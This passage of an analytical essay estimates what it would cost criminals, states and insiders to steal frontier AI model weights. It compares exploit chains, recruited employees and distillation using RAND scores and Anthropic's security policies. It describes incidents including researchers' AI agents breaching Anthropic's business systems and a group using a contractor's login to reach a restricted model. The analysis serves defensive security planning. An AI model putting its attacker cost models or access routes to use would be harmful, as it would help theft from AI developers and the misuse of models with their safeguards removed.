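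These scores are not suitable values for *p* in the formula, because RAND counted a step toward the weights as a success. If a theft takes four independent steps and each has a 60% to 80% chance of working (a score of 4), the whole theft has a 13% to 41% chance. If each step has a 56% chance, the whole theft has only a 10% chance.

The scores look high for a frontier AI company for two other reasons. Each score describes the most capable attacker in its class, so the 4 for bribery at OC3 may fit an unusually well-connected gang rather than a typical one. The scores also assume basic security, but RAND wrote in 2026 that most frontier developers might already be using the measures its lower security levels require, which would put them above that baseline.

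### Which attackers the companies plan to stop

Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security standard to keep model weights from criminal groups, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. In May 2025 it narrowed the standard's scope to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all "state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who work for a foreign state or under its pressure. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders.

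That matters a good deal for the insider route, because an employee recruited by an intelligence service is by definition a state-compromised insider. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also left out states with novel zero-day chains, so the company's statements are no evidence that either route is easier for a capable state. Anthropic does claim strong protection against criminals and employees acting on their own. If that protection lowers these attackers' success rate to 1%, a theft would cost them $75 million or more on either route.

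Anthropic will maintain or improve these protections under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. The policy also contains more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. For instance, once AI models can do the work of top research teams, developers should have security close to RAND's fourth level, which corresponds to OC4 attackers. They should also be able to withstand malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it said it had expected some safeguards, such as strong protection against misuse by states, to be difficult or impossible for one company.

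*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers, including Anthropic. Anthropic's choices don't show how well the other eleven protect their weights, or against which attackers.

A security control can raise the cost of one route more than the other. In a 2024 plan, Anthropic said it would remove permanent access to the weights. Employees would get temporary access only after giving a reason, confirming it on a hardware device and getting approval from others. If a recruited employee could persuade or deceive the approver 30% of the time, the success rate would fall from 10% to 3%, and the average cost of using a recruited employee would rise from $14 million to $42 million. An intruder who had taken over the same employee's account would need the same approval, so the cost of a theft using an exploit chain bought for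 one operation would rise from $12 million to about $28 million. An intruder who could break the approval system itself would avoid that increase.

Better detection also raises the cost of the human route more. Doubling the chance of exposure adds $6 million to the average cost of using a source and $2 million to the cost of hacking. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and to have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behavior by insiders. It also planned decoys, including fake model weights, and regular sweeps for listening devices.

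Entry to a company and theft of its weights need separate estimates, as an incident in October 2026 shows. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that AI agents got into the company's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours. The agents belonged to outside researchers at a group called Cathedral. The researchers reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including meeting notes, Slack messages and details of pay and job offers, according to *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026). Anthropic said it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, shut off the access the same day, and found that nobody had reached source code or weights.

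Getting into a frontier company can evidently be quick and cheap. It isn't clear whether the researchers tried to reach the weights, so the incident doesn't show how hard the remaining steps would have been. But the data they did reach could help a recruiter look for employees who felt underpaid or had complained about their managers, so a cheap intrusion could also make it cheaper to recruit an insider.

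### Attackers with $1 billion

For a state's top-priority operation, money hardly limits the choice. Even the $57 million theft, which uses a new exploit chain for every attempt, would take less than 6% of a $1 billion budget. Such a state would care more about speed and secrecy, and it could use both routes at once. If one hacking attempt and one recruitment campaign each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works would be 19%.

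Combining the routes may be better than running them side by side. Suppose a source inside the company supplies a network plan or plugs in a device, and this doubles the success rate of hacking from 10% to 20%. The average cost of a theft with the shared chain would fall from $7.25 million to $3.75 million. The state could then spend up to $3.5 million on that help, as long as the source didn't make exposure more likely. It could also recruit from among many more employees, since the source wouldn't need access to the weights.

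RAND gives bribery, extortion, candidate placement and zero-days the same score of 5 at this level, so its scores don't separate the routes here either. A state planning years ahead could try to place its own people at several companies, but one that wants next month's model would have to rely on the tools and sources it already has.

### Attackers with $10 million

An OC4 operation can afford several attempts but not unlimited ones, so the order of the routes matters most at this level. The table below counts only upfront spending, not the consequences of exposure. It again assumes that each attempt has a 10% chance of success, independent of the others.

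| Route | How the attacker spends $10 million | Attempts | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain shared by twenty operations | $250,000 for its share, $500,000 per attempt | 19 | 86% |
| Human source | $2 million held back for the payment, $600,000 per attempt | 13 | 75% |
| Chain bought for one operation | $5 million for the chain, $500,000 per attempt | 10 | 65% |
| New chain for every attempt | $5.5 million per attempt | 1 | 10% |

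A state with tools to share does best by hacking. An attacker who has to buy an exploit chain does better by recruiting an employee, at least before exposure is counted, even though the recruited employee was $2 million more expensive on average than a chain bought for one operation. A government that expects no serious consequences from a failed recruitment could reasonably choose to recruit.

However, an attacker could hardly run thirteen recruitment campaigns at one company. At the earlier estimate of $75,000 in officers' time per candidate, a $600,000 campaign covers eight people, so thirteen campaigns would need 104 candidates. If only forty employees have suitable access, the attacker runs out of candidates after five campaigns, and the chance of success is 41% however much money is left. Even 41% is optimistic, because the first person to report an approach could make the other 39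 more wary.

Repeated hacking has a similar but less severe problem. If each attempt has a 20% chance of being discovered, nineteen attempts would lead to about four discoveries, and a company that has caught an intruder four times will have changed its defenses. But the attacker can look for new flaws in new products, whereas the company decides how many people have access to the weights, and that number may be falling. For most states with a $10 million budget, hacking is probably the cheaper route. The exception is a state that already has a source in the right job, because it has already paid to find that person and may need to pay only for one more delivery.

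### Attackers with $1 million

A criminal group with $1 million can't buy the $5 million chain. Buying the three server-side exploits, which have a combined list price of $700,000, would leave it $300,000, too little for an attempt that costs $500,000. If AI brings the price of a suitable chain down to $500,000, the group would have just enough left for one attempt.

The group could also afford one recruitment campaign, which would leave $400,000 for the payment. That might be enough for a contractor with little to lose but not for a rich engineer. On either route, the group would get only one try, which would probably have much less than a 10% chance of success against a company that has built its security to stop criminals. RAND scores both bribery and individual zero-days at 4 for OC3, so its scores don't favor either route.

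The risk of arrest decides which route is better for a criminal gang. A gang in a country that won't extradite its members can hack from home at little personal risk, so hacking is the better choice for most gangs. That would change if an employee volunteered to steal the weights, because the gang could skip the $600,000 recruitment campaign and spend nearly all of its $1 million on paying the employee.

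An employee acting alone is also in OC3 and doesn't have to pay for an exploit chain or a recruiter, so this may be the cheapest route in cash. But an engineer with $20 million in shares and future earnings, and a 30% chance of getting caught, risks an expected loss of $6 million on each attempt. With a 10% chance of success, the engineer would have to sell the weights for $60 million to break even, before counting prison. An engineer who knew the company's controls well enough to have a 50% chance would need $12 million. A contractor with $500,000 at stake and the same 50% chance would need $300,000.

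The losses can also start before a conviction. The former OpenAI engineer charged over a recording device in a conference room has not been convicted. He must stay in custody, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*, after prosecutors argued that he had considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers responded to the case by calling for tighter limits on what AI company employees can access.

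### Attackers with $10,000

Neither route is realistic for an attacker with $10,000. That is a fifth of Crowdfense's list price for a home router exploit, and it would pay one officer for about six weeks of work on recruiting a single candidate. For this class of attacker, RAND scores bribery at 1 and individual zero-days at 2.

An attacker could pay to run an AI model that turns a known flaw into an exploit. RAND gives known flaws a score of 4 even at OC2, but it assumes the company is slow to install fixes, and a frontier AI company should be faster.

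For many purposes, attackers would do better to spend the money on using the model legally. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens, so $10,000 buys 250 million. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos is the same underlying model without some of the safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and only organizations Anthropic has verified can use it.

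### The group that got into Mythos

An attacker with almost no money may still be able to use a restricted model without permission. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a handful of people in a private chat group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's earlier practices. Other hackers had stolen that information from Mercor, an AI training startup.

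In the formula, *F* and *P* were apparently close to zero, and *m* was a few people's spare time. The group combined help from an insider, who did not work at Anthropic itself, with data from someone else's hack. It was still using the model when Bloomberg reported the access on April 21, though not for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond the vendor's environment.

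The group gained access to a model but didn't get its weights. Anthropic could cut off that access, and the group couldn't copy the model or retrain it to remove its limits. The case is therefore weak evidence that anyone could steal weights as cheaply. It also doesn't show that RAND's score of 1 for amateurs who attack through vendors is wrong, since that score is about getting closer to the weights.

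A company that shares a model has to trust many people. About 40 companies had permission to use Mythos Preview, and David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. He thought a leak was bound to happen, and said that if a random online group could get in, China must already have done so. His claim about China is a guess, but a reasonable one about access to the model. A state that only wants to use a restricted model for a few weeks may find a contractor's login much cheaper than a $5 million exploit chain or a recruited engineer.

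### Copying a model through its answers

Some attackers can get much of what they want without weights or a stolen login by using distillation, which means collecting a large number of a model's answers and training another model to imitate them. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that AI companies based in China were doing this to American frontier models (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). They called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). Anthropic has made similar accusations against Chinese developers including Moonshot and DeepSeek (The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, 2026).

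Distillation limits what such a company should be willing to pay for stolen weights. Suppose the weights would be worth $50 million to it, and a distilled imitation would be worth $40 million and cost $4 million to make. The imitation would yield $36 million, so the company should pay at most $14 million for the weights. Getting them through a source costs that much on average in the example, so the company would gain nothing over distillation. If the imitation were worth only $20 million, the company could pay up to $34 million for the weights.

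The answers are fairly cheap. The average cost of a theft with a shared chain, $7.25 million, would buy about 181 billion output tokens from Fable 5.2 at the published price. The buyer would also have to pay for input tokens, for accounts that Anthropic didn't notice and close, and for training the new model. RAND's experts were doubtful in 2024, giving distillation a 2 at OC4 and a 3 at OC5, although RAND marked it as a method that could change very quickly. The agencies' warning suggests it has become more practical since then.

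Other attackers would still pay the full price. Nobody can distill a model that its maker hasn't released, and a state may want that model. An imitation of Fable would also learn from answers that Fable's safeguards had filtered, so it would probably be weakest in cybersecurity and biology, while the stolen weights would include those abilities. Distillation therefore does most to reduce the price a commercial rival would pay for the weights, and least to deter a state or terrorist group that wants the abilities blocked in the public version.
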